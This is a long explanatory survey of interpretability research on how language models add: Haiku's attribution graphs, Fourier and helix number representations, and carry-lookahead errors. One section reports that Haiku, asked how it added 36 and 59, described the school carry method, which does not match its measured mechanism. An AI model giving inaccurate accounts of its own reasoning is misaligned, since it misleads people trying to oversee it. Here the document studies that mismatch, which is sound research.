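A feature for "the first number ends in 6 and the second ends in 9" avoids the problem. If each matching digit contributes 1 point and the threshold is 1.5, the feature activates only when both digits match. A later feature can respond to all sums ending in 5 by adding up the lookup features for 0 and 5, 1 and 4, 2 and 3, 6 and 9, and 7 and 8. The transcoder weights fit this arrangement, because features that promote answers ending in 5 receive input from the features for 6 plus 9 and 7 plus 8, among others.

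Lindsey and colleagues describe the 6-and-9 feature as responding to the two digits in either order. By the same argument, a feature that did this in one step would also be active either when both numbers end in 6 or when both end in 9. The feature must therefore depend on an earlier step or respond to more digit pairs than its label suggests.

The argument also applies only to units that add up their inputs and then apply a threshold. According to Ameisen and colleagues, both Haiku's neurons and the transcoder's features work this way. In Llama 3, a neuron multiplies two quantities instead, so it could in principle pick out a single sum in one step. For example, if one quantity were positive only for sums above 4 and the other only for sums below 6, their product would be clearly positive only when the sum is 5. Lookup features may therefore be less necessary in models like Llama.

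### A graph of heuristics

In Haiku's graph, lookup features feed features for the sum, which feed the answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore describe their result as a step from a bag of heuristics to a "Graph of Heuristics". Nikankin and colleagues' removal experiments could not reveal this sort of dependence.

They still call the parts heuristics because almost no feature represents the complete answer until the last layers. Many features also promote their own partial answers directly. The 6-and-9 feature, for instance, raises the logits of answers ending in 5 without relying on a later feature to do so. They see this as different from a coherent program that produces one confident output.

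It is less clear whether Haiku's method also counts as an algorithm. Haiku got 100 per cent of these sums right, and a combination of rough rules that never fails on numbers below 100 would count as an algorithm for those numbers. A graph of one sum cannot show that the same combination produced all the other answers, though the weights linking the addition features suggest that much of it is shared across sums.

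The 18-layer model has similar but less precise features, and it got 98.6 per cent of sums right. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that the imprecision may explain the errors. A simple way to check would be to sort the wrong answers by whether the last digit is correct. Poor size estimates should mostly produce answers that have the right last digit and are off by exactly 10, while faulty lookups should make the last digit wrong.

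### Suppressing parts of the sum

The researchers tested the graph by changing groups of features in Haiku itself. They set each feature to the negative of its normal activation because setting features to zero often had too little effect on the answer.

| Features suppressed | Result |
|---|---|
| "Ends in 6" | The last-digit path weakens, the size path mostly survives, and the answer becomes 98 |
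| "Ends in 9" | The last-digit path weakens, the size path mostly survives, and the answer becomes 91 |
| Rough size of either operand | The size path weakens and the last-digit path is unaffected |
| Lookup for 6 plus 9 | The probability spreads over a range of 5 |
| Sum ends in 95 | The probability spreads over a wider range |

These results support the claim that the model computes the answer's size and last digit along largely separate paths. When the researchers suppressed the last digit of either input number, the answer stayed in the nineties but its last digit changed.

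The particular wrong answers are harder to explain. Without "ends in 6", the model answered 98, perhaps because it used the 9 twice, and 9 plus 9 is 18. By the same reasoning, without "ends in 9" it should have used the 6 twice and answered 92, but it answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn that "such numerology must be taken with a grain of salt". The answer 98 also fits poorly with a size estimate of 92, because 88 is closer, so other features must have helped to keep the tens digit at 9.

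Some of these effects are better evidence than others. The graph's links are calculated from what a feature writes and what later features read, and the intervention changes exactly what the feature writes, so its direct effect on the next feature is almost bound to match the graph. The effects further along, and on the answer, are the real test of the graph. The researchers also usually tried the intervention over different ranges of layers and reported the range with the largest effect, which makes the effects look stronger than a fixed range would.

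### The same feature in journal dates and tables

The features from this sum are also active in text that does not look like arithmetic. The feature for tokens ending in 6 responds to "six" and to "June", the sixth month. Lindsey and colleagues searched ordinary text for places where the 6-and-9 lookup feature was active and found several that involved hidden additions.

One was a table of astronomical observations in which each period lasted 38 or 39 minutes. The feature was active where a period had begun at minute 6 and would end at about minute 45. Another was a business table in which costs rose by about 9,000 a row, and the feature was active where the cost went from 26,880 to 35,820.

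The best example is a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so a volume's year is 1959 plus its number, and volume 36 appeared in 1995. The attribution graph for the model's prediction of the year contains five recognisable features that also appear in the plain sums. They work alongside features for journals founded around 1960 and for journals founded in years ending in 0.

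The researchers then replaced the 6-and-9 feature with one for 9 plus 9. The predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected from 9 + 9 = 18. This is stronger evidence than the suppression experiments because the account correctly predicts a specific wrong answer. The result also counts against the idea that Haiku merely remembers "36+59=95" as text, since that memory would not help it date a journal.

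It is still unclear how the model recognises that a reference or a table calls for addition, and which numbers to add. Lindsey and colleagues leave both questions to future work.

The model must also be able to work out a sum without outputting the result. Given the line of code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", Haiku correctly continues with 27. The features for 4 plus 5 push it towards answering 9. Other features respond to the type of expression and indicate that a multiplication remains. When these are active, the same sum features also feed later ones that use 9 as an intermediate result. Based on one graph, Lindsey and colleagues suggest that this may be a general strategy, in which the model reuses the same lookups and the context determines what happens to the result.

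### Claude's own explanation

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku for 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it had got there, it replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is the method taught in school, but it doesn't match the graph. The researchers drew a new graph for the answer 95 in this conversation to check that the longer wording hadn't changed the mechanism, and found the same features.

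The explanation is partly right, because the model does use the fact that 6 plus 9 ends in 5. But according to the explanation, the model gets the 9 in 95 by adding the tens digits and a carried 1, whereas the graph shows it estimating the whole sum.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the difference to training. A model learns to explain sums by imitating the explanations in its training text, most of which presumably describe the school method. It learns to add through whatever weight changes improve its predictions. Because the two skills develop separately, the explanation need not match how the model adds.

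The mismatch is not certain, because the graph is incomplete and could have missed a carrying step. But Haiku's explanation isn't evidence of such a step, since Haiku could have written the same words however it had produced the 95.

This is a reason to doubt the explanations that models give of their own errors. A model that has ranked 9.11 above 9.8 may say that it compared 11 with 8. That may be true, but it can only be confirmed by examining the network. Steps that a model writes before its answer are different, because they become part of the text from which it produces the answer.

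### What the graph leaves out

The largest Haiku transcoder had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7 per cent, so it does not reproduce roughly a fifth of what the MLPs do. This is an average over many kinds of text, and the error on short sums may be smaller or larger. Error nodes influence other nodes in the graph, but the graph does not explain where their values come from. On one prompt, a disguised request for harmful software, almost every node on the disguised words was an error node.

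The stand-in also becomes less accurate when researchers disturb it. Ameisen and colleagues made matching changes to an 18-layer model and its stand-in. One layer later, the resulting changes still pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. This is a problem for a claim about the order of steps, which depends on effects travelling through several layers.

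Cross-layer features add to this problem. A model may strengthen the same information over several successive layers, but a single transcoder feature can write to all of those layers at once. This makes the graph shorter and easier to read, but its steps no longer match the model's. On a question about capital cities, Ameisen and colleagues found that their cross-layer features hid a possible loop in the model, in which features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforce each other.

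Goodfire also used a cross-layer transcoder to find features in GPT-2 for choosing a later year, and several looked different from the neurons in the earlier study. The transcoder may have divided the same computation into different parts. The same could be true of Haiku, since the lookup features are parts of a transcoder. Changing these features in the interventions affected the answer, but that doesn't show that Haiku itself divides the computation in the same way.

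Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe the published examples, which are successes, as proof that certain mechanisms exist, not as evidence of how common those mechanisms are. The addition example is better supported than most because of the operand plots.

The greatest limitation of this example for understanding errors is that Haiku gets 36 + 59 right. The graph suggests that the method could fail through a poor estimate or a wrong lookup, for example, but it does not show that real errors arise in these ways. A graph of a wrong answer might also be hard to interpret, because it includes only active features. If the error occurred because the 6-and-9 feature was inactive, that feature would not appear. Ameisen and colleagues recommend comparing two similar prompts, which would make its absence visible.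 For arithmetic, these could be a sum that the model gets right and a closely related one that it gets wrong.

Researchers outside Anthropic cannot do this with Haiku, because its weights are not public, but they can with open models. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released *circuit-tracer*, free software that draws such graphs and carries out the interventions, and tested it on models with up to 14 billion parameters. They reproduced two of Anthropic's other results on Google's Gemma-2-2B, one about state capitals and one about answering in different languages. The software also works with small models from the Llama and Qwen families, so someone could use it to compare a question about 9.8 and 9.11 with one about 9.1 and 9.11.

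### Adding attention to the graphs

The original graphs show the information that attention heads carry but not why a head attends to one token instead of another. This probably matters less for 36 + 59 than for many other prompts, because the heads have to bring the operands to the equals sign, as they do in Llama 3, and most of the interesting computation then happens in the MLPs. In a multiple-choice question, the answer may depend almost entirely on which option the heads attend to, and Ameisen and colleagues found the graph of one such question uninformative.

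Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled part of this gap. An attention head gives each earlier position a score, which it calculates by comparing the vector there with the vector at the current position. Each vector is approximately a sum of features, so the score splits into contributions from pairs of features:

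score = Σ (contribution of feature *i* here with feature *j* there) + remainder

The largest contributions suggest why the head attended to that position. Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each head contributes to each link in the graph. To keep this calculation manageable, they replace the transcoder with sparse autoencoders at every layer, so that each link passes through at most one layer of attention. With this change, links through the MLPs are no longer exact sums and may hold only for the prompt being studied.

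The method explains the individual scores better than it explains the final attention pattern. A head's attention is divided among positions, so a token may receive a lot of it because the other tokens had low scores. The researchers still have to look for such cases by hand.

In one example, Kamath and colleagues asked Haiku whether 18 + 5 = 23, yes or no. It correctly answered yes, and it answered no when they changed the 5 to a 6. They found no clear evidence that the model works out 18 + 5 and compares the result with 23, which would be the obvious method.

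Features at the 23 respond to numbers that are 5 apart, such as 18 and 23. Some attention heads compare these features with the second operand. One group attends more strongly when the two agree, and another when they disagree. The same heads help the model decide whether a banana is yellow or red. For the banana question, the researchers flipped the answer from yes to no by changing the colour features that the heads compare. For the sum, their evidence comes from attention patterns and calculated contributions, and they call their conclusions about these heads preliminary.

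Haiku therefore seems to check a sum differently from how it calculates one. A mechanism found with prompts such as "36+59=" may do little to explain why a model accepts a wrong sum that someone else wrote.

The attention method could also help test the claim in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* that the attention heads of one layer determine whether Llama compares 9.8 and 9.11 correctly. The original kind of graph takes the attention patterns for each question format as given, so it could not explain why they differ. Splitting the attention scores into pairs of features could show whether the heads respond to the question's format or to the numbers.

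## Numbers as rotations: the case for an algorithm

Claude 3.5 Haiku finds the last digit of 36 + 59 along one path and the rough size of the sum along another. Research on other models suggests a single procedure that would do both, in which a model stores each number as a set of angles and adds two numbers by adding their angles. If that is right, many of the rules in the bag of heuristics may be parts of an algorithm.

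### Adding on a circle

If the digits 0 to 9 are spaced evenly around a circle, like the hours on a clock face, neighbours are 36 degrees apart. The 6 is at 216 degrees and the 9 is at 324. Their angles add up to 540 degrees, or a full turn plus 180, and the 5 is at 180 degrees.

This circle has a period of 10, so numbers 10 apart share a position. For example, 36 is in the same place as 6, and 59 is in the same place as 9. The position on the circle therefore determines that 36 + 59 ends in 5, but not whether the answer is 5, 95 or 195. To choose between them, the model needs a rough magnitude. If it also places numbers along a line, and adding the two positions gives about 93, the nearest number ending in 5 is 95.

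Circles with other periods help too. With a period of 2, even numbers share one position and odd numbers share the opposite one. With a period of 5, multiples of 5 share a position. With a period of 100, neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a small error could turn 95 into 94. The circle is still a good guide to a number's approximate size.

A network can store a position on a circle as two coordinates, a cosine and a sine. For a circle with period *T*, let *w* be 360 degrees divided by *T*. The number *a* is then at (cos *wa*, sin *wa*), and two identities from school trigonometry give the position of a sum:

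cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

With a period of 10, the 6 is at (−0.81, −0.59) and the 9 is at (0.81, −0.59). The identities give (−1, 0), which is where the 5 is.

The model must then give each possible answer *c* a score. A third identity does this:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wc*)

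The score is 1 when *c* has the same position as the sum, and falls to −1 on the opposite side of the circle. The table adds the scores for 36 + 59 on four circles, assuming all four count equally.

| Possible answer | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 94 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 93 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 1.49 |
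| 90 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| 85 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |

The right answer has the highest total, but 85 and 105 are tied just below it. A model that adds this way should therefore be off by 10 in most of its wrong answers.

### Clocks and pizzas

Researchers first found this procedure in small networks trained on modular addition, in which numbers start again from 0 after reaching a limit, as hours do on a clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer network to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and subtract 113 if the total was 113 or more. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got all the training pairs right but almost none of the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it got nearly all the others right too, a delayed jump that researchers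 call "grokking".

The network represented the numbers as points on five circles, with periods that have no obvious meaning to a person. On one circle, adding 1 moves a number 14/113 of a full turn. Scores calculated from the third identity on these five circles explained 95 per cent of the variation in the network's own scores. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the network's scores with the calculated ones, its loss, a measure of its error, fell to about a fifth of its original value. Removing the five frequencies left the network doing no better than chance, while removing all the others slightly improved its performance. This is about as strong as evidence for an algorithm in a neural network gets, because whatever the formula left out did not help the network's performance.

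In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) then showed that similar networks can learn a different procedure for the same task. The identities require the network to multiply a coordinate of one number by a coordinate of the other. Attention can do this because it multiplies the information it fetches by weights that depend on the input. When the researchers trained a network to add modulo 59 with those weights held constant, it still learned to add, but by averaging the two numbers' positions on the circle.

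The circle of period 10 shows how this works. The point halfway between 6 and 9 lies inside the circle, in the direction of 270 degrees. Doubling 270 gives 540 degrees, and so 5 again. The midpoint of 1 and 4, which also add up to 5, is at 90 degrees, on the same line through the centre. Each possible answer has its own line, and the area closest to it looks like two opposite slices of a pizza. Zhong and colleagues therefore called this procedure the "pizza" and the earlier one the "clock". They score a possible answer *c* differently:

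clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The extra factor in the pizza formula is the midpoint's distance from the centre. For 2 and 7, which are opposite each other, this distance is 0, so the network cannot recover the answer from that circle. Researchers can therefore tell the procedures apart by checking whether the right answer's score depends on the difference between the two numbers. In the network with constant attention, the pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variation in the scores from a single circle, compared with 75 per cent for the clock formula.

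This network got 33 per cent of its sums right with only one circle and 91 per cent with three, because the circles fail on different sums. So even a network that only adds gets its answer by adding up the outputs of several unreliable parts, much as a bag of heuristics would, although here every part follows the same formula.

Small changes in a network's width or attention could switch it from one procedure to the other, and some networks learned more complicated ones. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes that these procedures share one abstract algorithm. Networks that process images can use circles too. According to *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026), a model that does modular addition with images combines periodic features through trigonometric identities.

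### Waves in pretrained models

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) found signs that language models put numbers on circles, although there is no obvious reason to do so because ordinary addition never wraps around to 0. They fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93", with numbers up to 260. It then got 99.7 per cent of new questions right.

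The researchers measured how strongly each layer promoted every possible answer, then used a Fourier transform to split the results into waves of different periods. For 15 + 93, the MLP in layer 33 mainly promoted even numbers, including the right answer, 108. Other layers promoted numbers near 108 or numbers with the same last digit. Across all the test questions, the strongest short waves had periods of around 2, 2.5, 5 and 10.

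Zhou and colleagues tested whether the model depends on these waves by removing either the short ones, with periods of about 10 or less, or the long ones. The table shows the model's accuracy after each removal.

| Part of the model | Long waves removed | Short waves removed |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLPs | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

The model made the mistakes we would expect. Without long waves in the MLPs, it usually got the last digit right but was off by 10, 50 or 100. Without short waves in attention, it was off by less than 6.

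Zhou and colleagues conclude that the MLPs estimate the size of the answer while attention works out its last digit. This conflicts with the evidence from GPT-J and Llama 3, where attention mostly carries the operands and the MLPs produce the answer. The extra training could explain the difference. Alternatively, attention may only have been carrying the operands, and removing its short waves may have destroyed their last digits. In that case, the experiment does not show where the model adds them.

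The waves come from the model's earlier training on text. When the researchers trained GPT-2-XL from scratch on only these additions, the model had no waves, reached only 94.4 per cent accuracy and was often off by one. A smaller GPT-2 reached 54 per cent from scratch, but 100 per cent when it started with the number vectors of a pretrained model.

### Fitting a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark went further and argued that pretrained models add with the clock procedure. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, with no extra training, on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. GPT-J got 80.5 per cent right and Llama 98 per cent. The researchers proposed that a model's vector for the number *a* is roughly a weighted combination of nine quantities, which are *a* itself and a cosine and sine for each of four periods:

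vector for *a* ≈ *C* × [*a*, cos(2π*a*/2), sin(2π*a*/2), …, cos(2π*a*/100), sin(2π*a*/100)]

The periods are 2, 5, 10 and 100, the angles are in radians, and *C* is a table of weights that the researchers fit to the model's vectors. With only one circle, the points would form a helix, like a spiral staircase, because adding 1 to the number moves the point around the circle and slightly higher.

To test whether GPT-J uses this structure, the researchers gave it a sum with the wrong first number, replaced that number's vector with the correct number's vector, and measured how much the correct answer's logit rose. In the best layer, it rose by 8.3 points with the real vector and by 7.2 with the helix approximation. An approximation from the nine directions in which the vectors vary most raised it by 6.1, and a polynomial raised it by 3.1. The helix also worked for numbers left out of the fit,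 but not when the researchers shuffled the numbers before fitting it.

The circles seem to provide precision that a line could not. A straight line fitted GPT-J's number vectors almost perfectly (R² of 0.997), but adding positions along it gave the right answer for fewer than 20 per cent of sums below 100. GPT-J itself got more than 80 per cent right.

In GPT-J, a few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the operands' helices to the last position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. The researchers also modelled the inputs to 4,587 important neurons as combinations of waves. When they used these modelled inputs and set all other neurons to their averages, GPT-J kept about 75 per cent of the accuracy it had with the real inputs.

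GPT-J's mistakes also fit the procedure. Its wrong numerical answers were 10 too low in 46 per cent of cases and 10 too high in 28 per cent. Zhou and colleagues had found that all the errors they collected from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were off by multiples of 10. But two paths like Haiku's would produce the same mistakes without any circles, so these errors are not evidence for the clock over the two paths.

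The case for a clock has larger gaps. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find the step in which GPT-J combines two helices into one. They suspect that it uses the trigonometric identities, but acknowledge that models could do this step in many ways, including something like the pizza. They count the helix for the sum as compelling evidence that all three models use the clock. This seems too strong, because a model that represents every number as a helix will represent the answer as one even if it found the answer in a lookup table.

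The fit is also weaker in Llama, the best of the three models at addition. The researchers suggest that Llama's neurons, which multiply two quantities, allow it to use additional methods. They may be right, but the clock algorithm also requires multiplication, so one might have expected it to fit Llama best.

The helix doesn't describe everything that models do with numbers, either. It did worse than the nine general directions for dividing by 5, multiplying by 1.5 and solving a simple equation. GPT-J's vectors also change abruptly at 100, which suggests that it represents three-digit numbers differently.

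### Waves that do no work

Later research has found periodic representations in many more models. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) examined how six models from three families represent numbers in ordinary sentences. Probes that assumed a wave-like representation could read the numbers from the models' internal activations, and did not do systematically worse than other probes on any of the six models.

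However, a wave can appear in the number vectors without being useful. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found waves of periods 2, 5 and 10 in every system they examined, including old word-vector programs. The same waves appeared even in a simple count of how often each number occurs in text, presumably because people write round numbers more often.

To find out when the waves carry usable information, the researchers trained several networks of about 300 million parameters on the same text, then tested whether a simple classifier could tell a number's last digit from its vector. The classifier was right about 87 per cent of the time with vectors from a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It did no better than guessing with vectors from an LSTM, an older type, even though the LSTM's wave of period 10 was stronger than the transformer's.

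This is possible because the strength of a wave depends only on averages. The average vector for numbers ending in 5 may be far from the average for numbers ending in 6, even though the individual vectors are so spread out that the two groups overlap. Fu and colleagues prove that a classifier cannot succeed without the wave but may fail even when the wave is strong.

They criticise Nanda and colleagues and their own earlier study for inferring too much from such waves. The criticism applies to only part of that evidence, since both studies also found that removing waves lowered accuracy. In published language models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters, the classifiers identified remainders on division by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly. The models therefore contain this information, but the result does not show how they use it to add.

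Fu and colleagues also found that the tokeniser affects whether circles form. They trained networks only on addition, with a token for every number up to 999. When the numbers spanned several tokens, each token of the answer was the sum of two tokens and any carry, minus 1,000 if that sum reached 1,000. This is modular addition, and the networks learned usable circles. When every operand and answer fitted into one token, the task did not require modular addition, and what the networks learned varied with the training method and the random starting point. The periods also depend on the base in which numbers are written. Training on sums in base 15 produced usable circles with periods 3, 5 and 15 instead of 2, 5 and 10.

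### Two descriptions of the same neurons

Nikankin and colleagues were responding to the study by Zhou and colleagues when they argued that waves are only part of the mechanism. They also objected that the model in that study had received extra training on arithmetic. This objection now matters much less, because Kantamneni and Tegmark found helices in models without such training, including two that Nikankin and colleagues had studied. The claim that models also use other kinds of rule is harder to dismiss.

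Many of the rules in the bag can easily be described as waves. A neuron that follows a wave of period 2 in the sum responds to even results. One with period 10 favours particular last digits. One with period 100 that fires only near the peak responds to a range of results, such as 40 to 60. The formula that Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted to each neuron has 27 adjustable numbers, which is enough to approximate many such rules. We would therefore expect a good fit whether the neurons belong to a rotation or follow separate rules.

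The two descriptions do not fully match. A wave of period 100 repeats, so a neuron that responds to results from 40 to 60 because of such a wave should also respond to results from 140 to 160. But Nikankin and colleagues describe their Llama 3 neuron for results between 150 and 180 as having a single range, with no second one between 50 and 80. This is not decisive, because the line in the helix could suppress the repeat. Rules about remainders on division by 3 or 7 are also hard to explain, because none of the four circles has a suitable period. In the networks that Fu and colleagues trained on text, classifiers could not find these remainders in the number vectors either. Either later layers compute these remainders, or some of the labels for such neurons are only loose matches.

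Ameisen and colleagues regard the two accounts as complementary. They see Haiku's features for the last digit and the rough size as essentially high-precision and low-precision versions of the clock. But some important features in Haiku, such as those for sums that start with 9 or 95, cannot be described in terms of waves. The numbers below 1,000 that start with 9 are 9, 90 to 99 and 900 to 999. These blocks differ in length and are unevenly spaced, so a few waves with fixed periods cannot pick them out. Ameisen and colleagues take this as a sign that the helix is an incomplete approximation. They also allow that some of the less important features they found may be by-products of an underlying periodic representation.

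GPT-J gets a fifth of these sums wrong, so it has no algorithm for them under the strict definition. It could still be carrying out a single procedure with some noise, which is the claim worth testing.

### Telling a noisy algorithm from separate rules

One test, taken from work on modular-addition networks, is to remove everything the formula does not explain. In the network that Nanda and colleagues studied, this slightly improved performance. In GPT-J, replacing the neurons' inputs with waves reduced accuracy by a quarter. If GPT-J uses one noisy algorithm, this drop comes from imprecise fits, and better fits with the same few periods should eliminate it. If part of its addition relies on separate rules, the drop should persist and be concentrated on the sums those rules cover, such as sums that start with 9.

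Even a persistent loss would not rule out an algorithm, because the researchers might be using the wrong kind of wave. For example, networks trained on modular multiplication seemed to need waves of every frequency, and so to use a less orderly method than networks trained on addition. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), this apparent disorder came from analyzing the networks with waves suited to addition.

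If numbers are written as powers of the same base, multiplying them means adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so 2 × 4 is 3⁶, which is 1. When the waves were based on these exponents instead of the numbers themselves, the network's representation needed only a few frequencies, and its neurons fell into clear groups. Whatever the helix does not explain in language models could be similarly orderly.

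Another test would be to move the first operand 12 degrees round the circle of period 10, a third of the distance from one digit to the next, and see where the sum ends up on that circle. Moving it a whole step would be less informative, because a lookup table would also give the answer for the next digit. If the model uses a clock, the sum should also move 12 degrees, whatever the second operand is. If it uses separate rules for particular digits, the sum should tend to stay where it was until the operand is close enough to the next digit to trigger a different rule. If a large set of overlapping rules moved the sum by the right amount for every angle and every pair of operands, those rules would be how the network carries out the rotation, and the two accounts would no longer disagree.

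## Carries, long sums and changes of wording: where addition fails

Most of the sums in the studies of neurons, features and rotations had answers that fit in a single token. Longer answers take several tokens, and a language model writes the most significant digits first. People adding on paper start from the right, because carries start there.

The order matters because the last digits of the numbers being added can change the first digit of the answer. For example, 347 + 652 is 999, but 347 + 653 is 1000. In both sums, the tens and the hundreds each add up to 9. In the second, the ones add up to 10, and the carry passes through both of the other columns. A model that writes one digit at a time has to write the 9 or the 1 before any other digit.

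### Looking one digit ahead

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, propose that models handle this with a shortcut. To choose a digit, the model adds up that column and predicts the carry from only the next column to the right. For 147 + 293, the hundreds add up to 3 and the tens to 13, which produces a carry, so the first digit is 4. For 147 + 255, the tens add up to 9, which produces a carry only if the ones supply one. The ones add up to 12, so they do, and the answer is 402. But the shortcut doesn't use the ones column, so the model has to guess whether the first digit is 3 or 4.

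They tested this on Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, which split numbers into single digits, using 100 sums for each of five carry patterns. The table shows how often the models got the first digit right.

| Pattern | Example | Mistral | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tens add up to 8 or less, no carry from the ones | 231 + 124 | 100% | 100% |
| Tens add up to 8 or less, carry from the ones | 236 + 125 | 100% | 99% |
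| Tens add up to 10 or more | 252 + 163 | 100% | 99% |
| Tens add up to 9, no carry from the ones | 256 + 142 | 71% | 86% |
| Tens add up to 9, carry from the ones | 246 + 155 | 77% | 81% |

The errors occur where the rule predicts them, but the scores in the last two rows are well above the 50 per cent that guessing would give, so the models must be using some information about the ones.

The results favour the one-digit rule over a rough estimate of the sum's size, like the one in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Such an estimate could fail on the same problems. If the hundreds add up to 3 and the tens to 9, the sum is between 390 and 408, and a small error could put the estimate on the wrong side of 400. But the estimate should also fail on sums like 161 + 240 = 401, where the tens add up to 10. If the problems in the third row were random, about 20 of the 100 were of this kind, yet neither model got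 more than one first digit wrong.

Baeumel and colleagues also trained probes to read the answer's digits from the models' activity as the models produced the first digit. The probes read the first digit well and the second less well. They recovered the last digit less than 24 per cent of the time, when guessing would give about 10. The researchers take this as evidence that the models do not use the ones digits at that point. But a model only needs to represent whether the ones digits produce a carry, and a probe for the last digit could miss this. A final 2, for example, can come from 1 + 1, which produces no carry, or from 7 + 5, which does.

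Baeumel and colleagues also use the rule to predict overall accuracy. The two tens digits can add up to anything from 0 to 18, and only one of these 19 totals leaves the first digit of the answer uncertain. Counting that case as right half the time, they expect the first digit to be right in (18 + 0.5)/19 = 97.4 per cent of sums. Gemma scored 97.1 per cent without an example in the prompt and 98.0 with one, and Mistral scored 94.6 and 97.5.

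The close match is partly luck. The 19 totals are not equally likely, because ten of the 100 possible pairs of digits add up to 9 and only one pair adds up to 0. With random digits, a tenth of sums are uncertain and the rule predicts 95 per cent accuracy. The models mostly do better than that because they get more than half of the uncertain sums right.

### Adding three or more numbers

Adding more numbers can produce larger carries. With four numbers, the ones can carry up to 3, so a tens total ending in 7, 8 or 9 isn't enough to determine the carry into the hundreds. In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256, the tens digits add up to 28, so the carry into the hundreds could be 2 or 3. It is 3 because the ones digits add up to 21, which brings the tens total to 30.

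With random digits, each extra number makes another tenth of the sums uncertain. The table compares the two versions of the prediction with the models' scores when the prompt included one solved example.

| Numbers added | Rule as published, first digit | Rule with random digits, first digit | Gemma, first digit | Mistral, first digit | Gemma, last digit | Mistral, last digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
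| 2 | 97% | 95% | 98% | 97% | 99% | 99% |
| 3 | 93% | 90% | 97% | 94% | 84% | 81% |
| 4 | 88% | 85% | 91% | 81% | 73% | 66% |
| 5 | 83% | 80% | 84% | 71% | 54% | 51% |

Baeumel and colleagues conclude that accuracy falls "precisely at the rate the heuristic predicts". This is roughly true of Gemma's accuracy on first digits, but Mistral's falls faster than predicted.

The last digit is a bigger problem for their explanation. It doesn't depend on any carry, yet with four numbers Gemma gets it wrong more than a quarter of the time and Mistral a third. The models evidently have trouble adding a column of four digits, even when no carry is involved. Limited lookahead therefore explains certain errors in sums of two numbers well, but only part of the sharp drop in accuracy on longer lists. The researchers suspect that models see few sums of eight or more numbers in training.

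### Where one token ends and the next begins

Llama-3-8B got the first digit right in every sum whose tens digits added up to 9. It writes a three-digit answer as one token, so it must compute all the digits at once, and the probes could decode all three.

Baeumel and colleagues gave Llama six-digit sums so that it would write each answer as two tokens. In 111,721 + 111,435, the hundreds add up to 11 and carry into the first token. In 111,382 + 111,634, the hundreds add up to 9 and carry only because the tens carry into them. Accuracy on the thousands digit dropped sharply for sums of the second kind. Llama therefore handles this kind of carry within a token but often misses it between tokens.

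The errors that Singh and Strouse found in GPT-3.5 fit this pattern. With commas in the numbers, the model missed 25 of 1,300 sums, and in 24 of them a digit was off by one. Without commas, when the answer was as long as one of the operands, 53 of 56 errors also had a digit off by one. The wrong digit was nearly always the last in its token, where a misjudged carry from the next token would appear. Accuracy did not depend on how many carries a sum had, which is consistent with the lookahead explanation because most carries are easy to predict.

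However, GPT-3.5 probably looked more than one digit ahead. The answers had three tokens and so two boundaries, and in about 19 per cent of random sums the column after at least one boundary adds up to 9. A model that looked only one digit ahead would have to guess in those cases and would get about 10 per cent of all answers wrong, but GPT-3.5 got only 2 per cent wrong with commas.

Singh and Strouse also tested why commas help. Spaces or hash signs in the same places worked about as well, so the benefit did not depend on the commas themselves. Adding spaces around the plus and equals signs, which gives the model more tokens to compute with, did not help. Grouping the digits from the right helped because it lined up the tokens of the operands and the answer. The gap was smaller in larger models, and all of these models date from 2023, so the size of the effect may be quite different today.

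*IGC* (2025), a paper on building a calculator into Llama 3.1 8B, describes another difficulty with grouping digits from the left. The second token is 456 in both 123456 and 1234567, but it stands for 456 in the first number and 4,560 in the second. The model therefore needs to know how long a number is to find a digit's place value. The six-digit sums in the lookahead study avoid this problem because they fill exactly two tokens.

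### Are wrong answers off by 10?

GPT-J usually writes short numbers as one token, and its most common error was being off by exactly 10. Both Haiku's two paths and addition on circles would predict this error. Models that write numbers digit by digit make a different kind of mistake.

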